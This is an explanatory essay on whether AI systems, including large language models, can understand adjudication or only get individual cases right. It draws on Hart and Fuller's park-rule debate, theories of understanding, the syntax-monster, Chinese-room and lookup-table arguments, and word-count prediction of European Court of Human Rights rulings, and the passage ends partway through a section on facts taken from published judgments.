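# Can an AI system understand adjudication, or does it only process individual cases?

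## What a judge does and what it means to understand a problem

In adjudication, someone decides a dispute by applying norms to the proofs and arguments that the parties present, and gives reasons for the result. Courts, administrative tribunals and arbitrators (private decision-makers whom parties can appoint in place of a court) all adjudicate. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now process the papers of a dispute and produce something that looks like a judgment and may well be correct. Case-level competence is the ability to give the right answer to individual disputes, whatever produces the answer. Understanding a problem, by contrast, means grasping how its parts depend on each other and what a solution is for, and therefore being able to handle new and altered instances for the right reasons. Experiments can help answer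 whether an AI system could understand adjudication in that sense, but they cannot settle the question until someone has said what judges do and what would count as understanding it.

### A park, a rule and 500 rulings

Lawyers' stock example of this comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a legal rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are harder cases. Hart explained that a general word has a core of settled meaning, where nobody doubts that it applies, and around it a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. In the penumbra, somebody has to decide whether the word applies and take responsibility for the decision, because the objects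 do not come already classified.

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, replied with an example in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens think it an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. A truck is about as standard a vehicle as there is, yet it seems odd to say that the rule obviously covers this one. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, counts the debate among the landmarks of modern jurisprudence and reads Fuller as insisting that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

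Suppose a developer trains a system on 500 past rulings under the park rule. In almost all of them the court kept out cars, vans and motorcycles, and in a few it let in prams and wheelbarrows. The system learns a pattern (wheels, an engine, room for a person) and from then on decides every case about a car or van correctly. Then three new disputes arrive, over Fuller's truck, an ambulance that drove in to reach a man who had collapsed, and an electric scooter.

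The truck fits the pattern, so the system keeps it out. But a truck on a pedestal can't hit anyone and makes no noise, so if the council wrote the rule for the safety and quiet of people on foot, the memorial harms neither. If the council also cared about how the park looks, the people who call the memorial an eyesore have a point. The ambulance is a different problem because it is loud and fast, so it falls within the rule's purpose as well as its words. Most people would still let it in, because saving a life matters more than keeping the park quiet. A strict judge might answer that only the council may write exceptions, and that would be a reason too. The scooter is slower than a motorcycle, faster than a pram and nearly silent, and a competent judge would notice before choosing that 500 rulings about cars do not settle its case.

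Hart had already described a bad judge who follows patterns in this way. This judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out three features (it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, it can propel itself) and treats them as necessary and sufficient in every case. A rule against vehicles in a park would then bar an electric toy car but allow bicycles and aeroplanes. Hart doubted that any real judge had been quite so blind. *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives the critics' version of the same worry. Someone who observes that every past case concerned a four-wheeled thing that ran on land and carried a person would admit helicopters and ban wheelchairs.

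Letting the truck in would not be enough to show that the system understands, though. It might have done so because one of the 500 rulings concerned a cannon on a plinth and the word "memorial" appeared in both files. Fuller's reply helps explain why ordinary cases cannot settle the matter. He argued that we can exclude a noisy car without asking what the rule is for, because the car has to stay out whether the rule is meant to preserve quiet or to protect people on foot from injury. In easy cases, every plausible purpose leads to the same result, and so does the crude pattern. A perfect score on another 500 cars would therefore be almost no evidence of what the system has learned.

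Altered cases are better evidence of understanding. The ruling on the truck should change if it is taken off its pedestal and driven round the park every November, but not if it is repainted. The ruling on the ambulance should change if it has no patient and the driver just wants to beat the traffic. Fuller's example of a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station five dollars works the same way. A passenger whose train is late is sitting upright, asleep, at three in the morning. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and a pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Anyone who decides by the word "sleep" would convict the passenger and free the man with the pillow. Fuller asked whether a judge who did the opposite would have broken faith with the law, plainly expecting the answer no.

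### What adjudication requires

In these disputes, the facts were already agreed. In a real court, the ambulance driver might swear that the dispatcher sent him while the dispatcher has no record of the call, and the judge has to find out what happened before applying any rule. The judge also has to decide which rule applies, since a national statute on emergency vehicles may override the council's rule. The judge can then interpret that rule, which is the step Hart and Fuller argued about.

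Police officers also find facts and interpret rules, so these tasks don't distinguish judges. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) thought the distinguishing mark was how the affected people take part. Adjudication guarantees the parties an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. A judge at a livestock fair is also supposed to be impartial and may let the farmers argue for their animals, but the office doesn't require it. Voters hear arguments too, but no institution assures a campaigner that anyone will listen. Fuller remarked that a voter who falls asleep in front of the television does not deserve the condemnation due to a judge who sleeps through the arguments of counsel.

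The duty to give reasons follows from this. If the parties take part only through argument, a decision with no pretence of rationality makes the hearing a farce. Fuller called this a "burden of rationality" and thought that no other way of ordering society bears it. A farmer who swaps potatoes for onions need not defend the trade on general grounds; it is enough that the trade was good for him. But a litigant who claims a right appeals to a principle by which others can test the claim, and the judge has to address that principle.

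Working lawyers say much the same. Legal Action Group, a British charity that publishes legal handbooks, tells readers that a tribunal decision without reasons is arbitrary and so not judicial, though the tribunal need not always give those reasons to the parties. Wolters Kluwer's arbitration commentary, *The Duty to Give Reasons*, describes a court's criticism of an award whose panel found an issue difficult and, the court inferred, simply adopted a convenient compromise. According to the commentary, repeating the parties' arguments and then announcing a conclusion is not reasoning. This probably matters for assessing machine-written judgments, because a fluent text generator can easily restate both sides and name a winner.

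A judge also has to decide cases in which the evidence leaves a fact in doubt. A historian can leave open whether the dispatcher made the call, but a court must reach a result, so the law supplies rules for deciding under doubt. The standard of proof fixes how strongly the evidence must support a claim for the court to accept it, and the burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence falls short. A judge who applies these rules properly recognizes that the evidence does not settle the point and knows what follows from that.

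Courts should not take on some disputes at all, or should not handle them in the usual way. Fuller called a task "polycentric" when each part of the solution changes what the right solution is for every other part. A Mrs Timken left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without dividing them up. Whichever museum got the Renoir might care less about the Cézanne and more about something else, so neither side would have a clear issue to argue. In Fuller's less obvious example, a court holds a railway negligent because it built no underpass at one crossing, and nothing distinguishes that crossing from the others on the line. Building underpasses everywhere might cost more lives, through blasting accidents for instance, than it saved. Although the ruling appears to decide a case between two parties, it is in effect a poor transport policy.

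Fuller thought that nearly every case has some of this in it, because a decision may act as a precedent, an earlier decision that a court must or may follow in a similar dispute. Lawyers could later cite the ruling on the electric scooter in a dispute about a disabled visitor's mobility scooter. A system that treats each dispute in isolation could decide every one correctly and still miss how its decisions affect later cases. A human judge can miss this too, and a later court then has to repair the doctrine. Fuller thought adjudication copes through this slow, case-by-case repair.

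### How far the law decides cases

Legal norms differ in how much they leave to the judge. A rule fixes the result once the judge has found the facts it specifies. A driver who was doing 40 in a 30 zone, for example, has broken the limit. A standard, such as reasonable care, requires the judge to weigh the circumstances. The park norm is worded as a rule. The council could instead have written a standard, such as a ban on anything that unreasonably disturbs people on foot. The ambulance would then be an easy case, but any motorcyclist could argue that the disturbance was reasonable. Case-level competence probably goes further under rules than under standards, though an unusual enough object, such as the memorial, can turn a rule into something like a standard.

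People also disagree about how far legal norms control judges' decisions. Formalism is the view that judges do or should decide by legal rules alone. Legal realism, which flourished in the United States in the 1930s, holds that other considerations also shape what judges decide. In their extreme forms, both views leave almost no question about whether an AI system understands adjudication. If law were a closed system of deductions, a program that deduced correctly would have everything a judge needs. The realist Karl Llewellyn wrote in 1930 that the law is what officials do about disputes, and on that view a program that predicted what officials do would know all the law there is to know.

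Hart accepted neither extreme. He pointed out that a judge can use logic to work out what follows from classifying the scooter as a vehicle, but logic doesn't help with the classification itself, which is the central part of the decision. He replied to the more radical realists that there can be no borderlines without lines, and that a court with only open questions would have no real rules. He also noted that Llewellyn later took back the 1930 remark as "unhappy words when not more fully developed".

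For Hart, then, a judge in the penumbra chooses in light of social aims, and so makes a little new law. Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who succeeded him in his Oxford chair, disagreed. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he argued that a judge should look for the interpretation that fits existing statutes and decisions well enough and gives them the best moral justification. Two readings of the park rule, "no engines" and "nothing that endangers or disturbs people on foot", might fit the 500 rulings equally well. The second justifies them better, since hardly anyone has a reason to object to engines as such. On Dworkin's view, the law may already determine whether the scooter rider is entitled to win before the judge has worked it out.

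This disagreement affects what we should require of a machine. If a system reports that the law does not settle the scooter case, Hart could call that correct, while Dworkin would suspect that the system had given up too early. Both could accept the weaker claim that a good decision-maker notices when the legal materials would not lead able judges to the same answer.

Hart and Dworkin also differ on morality. Hart insisted that a decision can be intelligent and purposive without being moral. His example was a court under the Nazi regime that chose its sentences to terrorise the public. Unlike a mechanical judge, such a court would be deciding in the light of aims, but the aims would be vile. If he is right, one can understand a rule's purpose without sharing it, so an AI system could understand a wicked legal order. Dworkin's theory leaves less room for this, because his concept of justification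 is itself moral.

In *Algorithms and adjudication*, Lucy (2023) uses this tradition to criticise the idea that algorithms could replace judges in hard cases. He calls his target "technological evangelism", a position that makes claims about the certainty, determinacy and partiality of law and adjudication. He concludes that its supporters are not explaining adjudication as lawyers know it, and would in effect replace it with something else. The criticism seems fair against anyone who believes that enough computing power would find a determinate answer to every dispute. It is less clear what it proves about a system that does not assume this and can identify hard cases, since Lucy's argument addresses a theory of law that some enthusiasts hold but an AI system need not rely on.

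### What philosophers mean by understanding

Philosophers usually explain understanding by contrasting it with knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) observes that a person can know that it is raining just by looking, while knowing almost nothing about why it rains or what rain is. Understanding is harder to acquire and has more structure. It also differs from the feeling of understanding, the "aha" moment, which the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Readers of fluent machine-written judgments have reason to be careful, because a text can give them that feeling regardless of what produced it.

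The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* quotes Jonathan Kvanvig, who takes understanding to be a grasp of the "explanatory and conceptual connections" between pieces of information about a subject. He has in mind whole subject matters, such as politics, and the article distinguishes this "objectual" understanding from understanding why some particular thing is so. Adjudication is a subject matter in Kvanvig's sense. A system might understand many particular things, such as why the ambulance may enter the park, without understanding much about adjudication as a whole.

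Stephen Grimm's account is closer to the altered cases above. *The Value of Understanding* (Grimm 2011) returns to a Greek ideal of seeing how the parts of the world are systematically related. Grimm explains this relation further in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*. Things are one way and could have been another, and a person who understands grasps what the difference depends on. The ambulance with a patient is allowed into the park and the empty one is not, and the difference depends on the emergency. A park keeper whose boss has told him "ambulances are fine" has a true belief and will usually act correctly, but he has not grasped this dependence.

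Philosophers disagree about where these connections are. Some locate them among a person's beliefs, as relations of logic and coherence, and others locate them in the world, as relations of cause and dependence. The disagreement matters for law because a system could represent very well how legal doctrines support each other, yet have a poor grasp of the facts those doctrines exist to deal with, such as the fact that trucks injure people.

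Alison Hills, an Oxford philosopher, made the metaphor of "grasp" more concrete with a list of abilities. Someone who understands why a thing is so can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason for the conclusion, and she can do both in a similar case. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, objects to the inference, common among philosophers, that understanding must therefore be a kind of know-how. She argues that ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same kind of abilities. Her objection concerns how to classify the abilities, so they can still be used as evidence of understanding whether or not she is right. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, proposes that to grasp a property is, roughly, to be able to recognise instances of it. Someone who grasps "danger to people on foot"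 should be able to recognise it in a scooter, a galloping horse or a low-flying drone.

David Marr, a British neuroscientist, drew a distinction that none of these accounts quite contains. In *Vision* (1982), he separated what an information-processing system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute, from the representations and step-by-step procedure it uses. The physical machinery was a further level. He used the example of a cash register, whose procedure for adding can be described in full without explaining why a shop needs addition rather than multiplication. Similarly, two systems might give identical rulings on the park, one by finding the most similar past case and the other by estimating the risk to walkers. They would compute the same thing in different ways, and a list of their rulings would not show which system used which method.

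### Four signs of understanding

These accounts suggest four things to look for in a system that decides disputes. The list is a working tool for comparing very different kinds of evidence. None of the philosophers above proposed it, and it is not a legal test.

1. Right answers on new and altered disputes. This comes from Hills's abilities and from Grimm's idea of dependence. The ruling should follow the facts that matter (is there a patient?) and ignore the ones that do not (what colour is the truck?).
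2. Stated reasons that drive the decision. Fuller's parties argue in order to affect the result, so the reasons in the judgment should be the ones on which the result turned. If a system writes that the truck may stay because it stands still, it should rule differently on a truck that moves.
3. A grasp of what a rule is for. This is Marr's "why", and it is also what Fuller missed in Hart's account of the core. It shows most clearly where words and purpose come apart, as with the memorial, or where the rule should yield, as with the ambulance.
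4. Recognition of what the materials leave unsettled. Hart's penumbra is one source of doubt and missing evidence is another. Someone who grasps how the parts of a problem connect should also be able to tell where a connection is missing.

These signs are evidence of understanding but don't define it, and a system may show some and lack others. Each is also easy to imitate without understanding. A system can get altered cases right because its training data contained similar alterations, and it can call every question difficult. Philosophers who hold that correct output is never enough for understanding will want evidence beyond behaviour.

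Lawyers call the reasons offered to justify a decision its rationale, as distinct from whatever caused the decision. Legal realists long suspected that the reasons given in judicial opinions often differ from the actual causes of the decisions. Anyone who says a machine lacks understanding because its reasons came after its verdict should be ready to say the same about some judges.

### How a language model produces an answer

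Developers first train an LLM on a task that is not specific to law. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it to reduce its errors. Developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, people's ratings of its answers, and problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows requests and writes out intermediate steps before it concludes. To answer a question about the scooter, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The selection usually involves some chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) dispute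 the sceptical view that such a system only matches patterns of words. They argue that the training task reveals little about how a model performs it, and that research on the inner workings of models has found more organisation than counting words would require. They sort these findings into three tiers of understanding, and also report that models use cruder shortcuts alongside the better mechanisms. The same model could therefore decide the truck case by something like the purpose of the rule, and the scooter case by a resemblance between words.

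## The argument from a machine that predicts every judgment

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that no court should let an LLM decide cases, even if it predicted text so well that it always produced the exact opinion a good judge would have written. Because he grants that the machine gets every answer right, critics can't refute him with test scores and have to dispute one of his premises.

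### The Martian and the syntax monster

The Martian comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a thing is made of and which forces act on it, then calculates the result from the laws of physics. Dennett imagined Martians who were such good physicists that they could predict the day's closing figures on Wall Street from the movements of subatomic particles. People ordinarily take the intentional stance, attributing beliefs and desires to the brokers and expecting them to act sensibly on both.

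Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds a "syntactical stance". Someone who takes this stance predicts the words of an unwritten text from how words follow one another in a vast body of existing text, giving extra weight to a particular author's habits. His syntax monster does this without error, because it lives in a universe where statistical patterns fix every text in advance. The monster reads the parties' briefs and prints the opinion the human judge would have written. In another universe, the Martian does the same after calculating where the ink would have landed. Suppose people in both universes hand their courts over to these creatures.

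Tom then loses a case, has to pay Chris ten shillings, and asks why. If the Martian answered truthfully, he would describe an arrangement of particles. The monster would report that certain characters occur with a certain regularity in certain texts. Tom wanted to know what justifies taking his money, and neither answer is relevant to that. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle and not pay. He could do the same if a human judge's only explanation was that she had missed lunch, even if that really was the cause of her ruling.

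The complaint applies only where reasons matter. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, since the economist also works from causes and correlations. A newspaper could even print the monster's prediction of what its literary critic would write. But litigants expect a judge to decide for the right kind of reasons, an expectation close to what Fuller called the burden of rationality.

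Ebrahimi Afrouzi claims that real AI systems share the syntax monster's defect because they too work from correlations, whatever data they use. Real systems are not syntax monsters, and he doesn't claim that they process only syntax.

1. A judge should decide on the basis of a rationale, meaning reasons that are at least the right sort of answer to a request for justification.
2. Correlations and physical causes are not the right sort of answer.
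3. AI systems, present and future, decide on the basis of correlations (and perhaps causal inferences) alone.
4. Their decisions therefore lack the rationale that judgments should have, even when they match a good judge's decisions word for word.

The standard requires reasons, but they do not have to be good ones. "The court finds for Chris because there is a rule that it should" would meet the standard. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks even a tyrant's whim would meet it, so he is not comparing machines with an ideal judge.

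He is also willing to assume that the monster fully understands the meaning of what it prints, and that an AI system might be conscious, so he isn't claiming that machines lack understanding. Similarly, a barrister who predicts that a hostile judge will rule against her may understand the judge's reasons very well without adopting them. If the argument works, it shows that AI systems must lack one of the four signs of understanding, namely stated reasons that drive the decision. It leaves open whether they could show the other three.

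### Searle's room and Block's table

Two older thought experiments are about understanding itself. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against the rulebook and copies out other shapes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle said the man understands none of it. A computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Morrison (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, applies the example to automated judges and suggests that a machine's lack of "true intelligence" may keep it from meeting the demands of the US Constitution. If the papers in the dispute over Fuller's truck came into the room in Chinese, the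 man could send back a well-reasoned ruling without knowing the case was about a truck.

According to the "systems reply" to Searle, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would be running a second system in his head, whose understanding he doesn't share. Neither side has a decisive argument, but the reply does identify a gap in Searle's, because we can't conclude that a whole lacks understanding just because one of its parts does. A judge knows what a vehicle is, although no single neuron in her head does.

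The same reply also challenges the Martian example. To predict an opinion from physics, the Martian has to track the judge's brain while she thinks. If her reasoning consists of what her brain does, his calculation includes a complete working model of that reasoning, including the step where the emergency outweighs the quiet of the park. The Martian may not care about the emergency, but his prediction depends on a model of someone who does. The syntax monster can predict opinions without such a model only because its inventor stipulates a universe where patterns of text are enough, and nobody knows whether they are enough in ours.

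Ned Block, another American philosopher, described a simpler machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence belonged to the programmers. A judicial version would store a ruling for every possible case file. Changing the facts of a case wouldn't reveal that the machine only looks up rulings, because it would also have stored rulings on the ambulance with no patient and the truck that someone drives round the park every November.

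Searle leaves the contents of his rulebook vague, so it is hard to know what the man's program does. Block says exactly how his machine works, and few people would say that a lookup table understands anything. His example therefore shows more clearly that right answers are not enough for understanding and that how a system reaches them matters.

His example also helps explain why altered cases are useful evidence about real systems. Suppose case files were only 100 words long and only ten words could sensibly come next at each point. The table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that does well on a wide range of new disputes can't have stored every answer, so it has to work something out, though what it works out may be much cruder than law.

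### Weizenbaum and McCarthy on what judges know

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum reported that John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of AI research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy's own answer was that there is nothing.

The question treats a judge's expertise as a stock of information, and it is hard to think of any item that nobody could enter into a computer. Weizenbaum took a different approach. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and may get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). This is close to the conclusion about the syntax monster, which came almost half a century later and by another route. *Judging Computation*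 (Berry 2024) quotes more of the passage, which ends by advising us not to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since we have no way of making them wise, so the advice would no longer apply if someone found a way.

McCarthy reviewed the book critically, and the two men exchanged replies in April 1976. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied that he had put any limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that because a computer learns from a different experience of the world, its intelligence must stay alien to some human affairs. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, disagreed and cited deafblind people, who nevertheless develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's.

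McCarthy's example shows that a mind can do without much of ordinary experience, but not that it can do without all of it, because deafblind people still have bodies and families and can still be hurt. Neither man discussed courts in these replies, but their disagreement also applies to law. A judge who applies a standard like "unreasonable disturbance" draws on knowing what it's like when a motorcycle goes past a sleeping baby. An LLM's training text contains thousands of descriptions of such things. McCarthy might have expected these descriptions to be enough, and Weizenbaum would have doubted it.

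### Is a persuasive opinion enough?

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, rejects the demand that a judge's stated reasons be the real basis of the decision. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes a competition between software and human judges. If the software regularly writes more persuasive opinions, and its operators can protect it against hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* describes this as the legal version of the Turing test, with a panel of people comparing the opinions, and reports his slogan: "wise, merciful, compassionate, and judicious is as it does". Volokh requires the machine to state reasons that support its decision, but deliberately does not require it to explain why it reached that decision.

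This view has considerable merit. An appeal court can't inspect a trial judge's mind either, so it reviews what she wrote. A litigant who receives the right result with good reasons has received most of what the legal system can check.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that reasons that played no part in a decision are not its basis, whoever wrote them. An onlooker could make up a justification for the Martian's rulings too. This mostly restates the disagreement, but his point about cases where nobody knows the right answer in advance is better. If good opinions could be written for either side of the electric scooter case, the rider has to accept losing on the ground that the process was defensible. An LLM can write a persuasive opinion for each side within minutes, so the rider cannot learn why he lost from the quality of the winning opinion.

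Panels can also be too easily impressed. Weizenbaum learned this from ELIZA, the chatbot he wrote in the 1960s, which played a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning the user's sentence into a question. He ranked "everybody" above "I", so a complaint about everybody could bring the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Berry recounts that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. A panel of lawyers reading dozens of opinions would be harder to fool than someone chatting to ELIZA, but they would still be judging how persuasive the opinions were.

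Two other law professors told Axios what they thought such a competition would miss. Ian Kerr said that the process is the point. Ryan Calo said that an algorithm could have produced Dred Scott or Korematsu but would not know decades later that it had misjudged. In those decisions, the US Supreme Court denied citizenship to Black Americans and upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. Calo's objection is weaker now in one respect, since a model trained on later writing will readily call both decisions wrong. He could fairly answer that the model is repeating a verdict that people reached without its help. But most of the justices who decided those cases didn't see the mistake at the time either.

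Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, goes further than Volokh. He imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and an official language model, Judge.AI, applies them. He argues that textualists, who hold that judges should follow the meaning of a law's text, have to welcome this. His example also raises a difficulty for the syntax monster argument. Ebrahimi Afrouzi exempts traffic lights from that argument because the law, not the light, requires drivers to stop on red. But suppose Kieffaber's legislators pass a statute requiring the loser of a case to pay whatever sum Judge.AI prints. If Tom asks why he has to pay, he can be told that the statute requires it, which is a reason of the right kind.

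Ebrahimi Afrouzi could say that a rule must guide the choice between Tom and Chris, and that a rule telling Tom to obey the result is not enough. That requirement is sensible, but it is stronger than requiring some normative ingredient somewhere in the process. Some existing practice would also fail it, as he accepts, because judges in many jurisdictions already issue payment orders by copying them from software.

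### What "correlation" describes

The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI systems decide by correlation alone. Ebrahimi Afrouzi supports this claim with an example from content moderation. Developers train a system to flag hate speech by giving it posts that people have labelled. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues found in 2023 that people asked whether a post breaks a rule against hate speech say yes less often than people asked whether it contains hate speech, so a system trained on answers to the second question flags too many posts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the researchers had simply found a better predictor of what a human moderator would do. He thinks all progress in AI is of this sort, and that when we say a machine "decides", we mean that it predicts what people will regard as right.

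However, "correlation" may describe how a system was trained without describing what it now computes. A child who earns marks for matching an answer key is trained on a correlation, but she may still learn long multiplication. Similarly, a system trained only on past rulings about the park might learn to estimate the risk to walkers. If its output then gave the risk of injuring a child as the reason to keep the scooter out, that could be a true account of why it ruled as it did.

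The claim that every AI system predicts what people would approve of is also too strong. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and used no human games. It could still be said to rely on correlations between moves and wins, but in that broad sense almost anyone who learns from experience relies on correlations, including a law student working through old cases. Relying on correlations in this sense therefore doesn't show that a learner has no reasons. Law, unlike chess, has no agreed way to score a result, so training an AI system for legal work depends much more on human judgments, and the description of AI as predicting those judgments fits better there.

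A definition of AI can't settle whether a system decides for reasons. Someone has to investigate what a given network computes and whether its stated reasons affect its answers. None of this proves that any existing system does decide for reasons. If a system rules on scooters by how closely words resemble each other, Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right about that system.

### Neurons work by causes too

A judge's brain consists of cells that respond to electrical and chemical signals. An explanation of her ruling at that level would be as useless to Tom as the Martian's answer. If a complete causal description excludes reasons, then human judges don't have reasons either.

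Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that this would discredit human courts without helping the case for machines. He adds that the comparison confuses two levels. Neural activity corresponds to the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, while a judge's conscious reasoning corresponds to the statistical processing. He says an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of circuits, but reasoning can't be reduced to the activity of neurons.

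He is right to separate the levels, but this also helps his opponents. If one system can have several true descriptions, the statistical description of a network need not be the highest-level one. Above the arithmetic there might be a process best described as weighing noise against an emergency. To rule this out, he would need to show that arithmetic can never give rise to reasoning in the way he thinks neurons do, and calling algorithms reducible doesn't show that. He also places human justification at the level of conscious reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that consciousness makes no difference to his argument.

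Some human decisions also pose a problem for Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges*, remarked that judges are "preeminently capable of rationalizing their results". Juries usually give no reasons, and jurors may have different reasons for their votes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls the point about juries powerful. He suggests that juries decide facts, which may not need a normative rationale, or that each juror's private reasons are enough. If neither answer works, he is prepared to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

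### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Many people suspect that the deeper problem with all these machines is that they experience nothing. Smith (1998), a Canadian law professor who ran a research project on AI and law, defended a version of that view in *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*. He listed four necessary conditions of human intelligence: consciousness, a self, perception and language. He relied partly on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described patients with damage to the emotional part of the brain. They could work out the best plan of action and still be unable to act on it. Smith concluded that intelligence needs emotion and that emotion needs a body. He thought legal language depends on perceptions and feelings that a machine manipulating symbols does not have.

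Smith also held that language and consciousness are each necessary for the other. When he wrote, Smith noted, no computer could handle language as well as a two-year-old. LLMs can now draft legal opinions, so a follower of his has to say either that they are conscious or that what they produce isn't language in the full sense. Both positions are possible, but the second needs some support beyond the fact that a machine produced the text. One of his own examples also poses a difficulty for his view. People who read the sign "USED FOOD EQUIPMENT FOR SALE" understand that the equipment is second-hand, and not the food, without consciously considering it. So at least part of the process of understanding happens outside awareness, although Smith could say that this happens only in creatures that are conscious of other things.

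Dennett defended the other side, arguing in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of many competences, with no further ingredient. In his essay about the Martians, he argued that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great variety by crediting it with beliefs really does have them, and that a Martian who saw only particles would miss a real pattern. Ebrahimi Afrouzi draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the essay, that describing a machine as having beliefs proves nothing because we can describe even a thermostat that way. By Dennett's standard, a system that dealt properly with the truck, the ambulance, the scooter and a great many other disputes would understand them, whether or not it felt anything.

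Block's table is a counterexample, since its answers would fit the same pattern. A follower of Dennett can reply that no such table could exist. That is true, but it doesn't quite answer a point about what understanding is. It is safer to say that understanding depends partly on how a system works, and that nobody has shown that the right way of working must involve experience.

Understanding some cases may still require consciousness. A judge who sets compensation for chronic pain seems to need some idea of what pain is like, and a machine could process everything patients have written about pain and still lack that idea. Yet judges regularly assess injuries they have never suffered, relying on testimony, medical evidence and earlier awards. If this task requires experience, the judge's own experience need not be very close to the claimant's.

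## Predicting court decisions from text

Researchers have tried to predict judgments by computer since at least the 1960s, though no real system predicts them as well as the imaginary syntax monster. A program that reliably predicted the outcomes of new cases would show one sign of understanding. But to interpret its score, we need to know what information it had and how well it could have done with no grasp of law.

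### Counting words in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) tried to predict its decisions from text alone. They collected 250 cases about torture and degrading treatment, 80 about fair trials and 254 about private and family life. For each right, they chose equal numbers of cases in which the Court had and had not found a violation, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

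For each right, the researchers took the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases and recorded how often each appeared in each case, without analysing grammar. They also grouped phrases that tended to appear in the same cases into 30 topics. A learning algorithm then gave each phrase and topic a weight, positive if it pointed towards a violation and negative if it pointed away. To classify a case, the program multiplied each frequency by its weight, added up the results and predicted a violation if the total was high enough. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, rotating until every case had been tested. On average, it was right 79% of the time.

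That is a good score for a method that can't interpret sentences. Before counting, the researchers deleted very common words, using a standard list that includes "no" and "not". The program therefore received the same words from "the guards beat the applicant" and "the guards did not beat the applicant". One topic that counted towards an unfair trial contained the words "January", "February" and "September". Changing one decisive fact in a case, such as whether the ambulance in the park has a patient, would have changed a few of the 2,000 counts but probably not the prediction.

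The program did pick up some real patterns in the case law. Words about long prison sentences made it less likely to predict a finding of degrading treatment, and the Court does usually reject complaints about long sentences. But the program did not understand why, and the people who built such programs did not claim that they could. Slides about this research on the Council of Europe's website list as one limitation that such models "do not understand language or 'meaning'".

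Aletras and colleagues were more interested in what their results suggested about human judges. Predictions based on the part of each judgment that describes the circumstances of the case were correct about 76% of the time, compared with 62% for the part containing legal argument. They took this as some support for legal realism, since judges seemed to respond to the facts more than to the law. But they cautioned that many of the cases had no separate section of legal argument, and that disputes that reach Strasbourg may be the ones in which the law was already unclear.

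### Facts that the court wrote afterwards

The larger difficulty is that the program read the facts in the Court's own published judgments. Suppose a judge has to decide whether the ambulance driver in the park had an emergency call. If she believes him, her judgment will say that he was answering a call. If she doesn't, it will say that he drove in without one. A program can work out who won from either sentence, but only because the judge has already made the difficult decision about whether to believe the driver.

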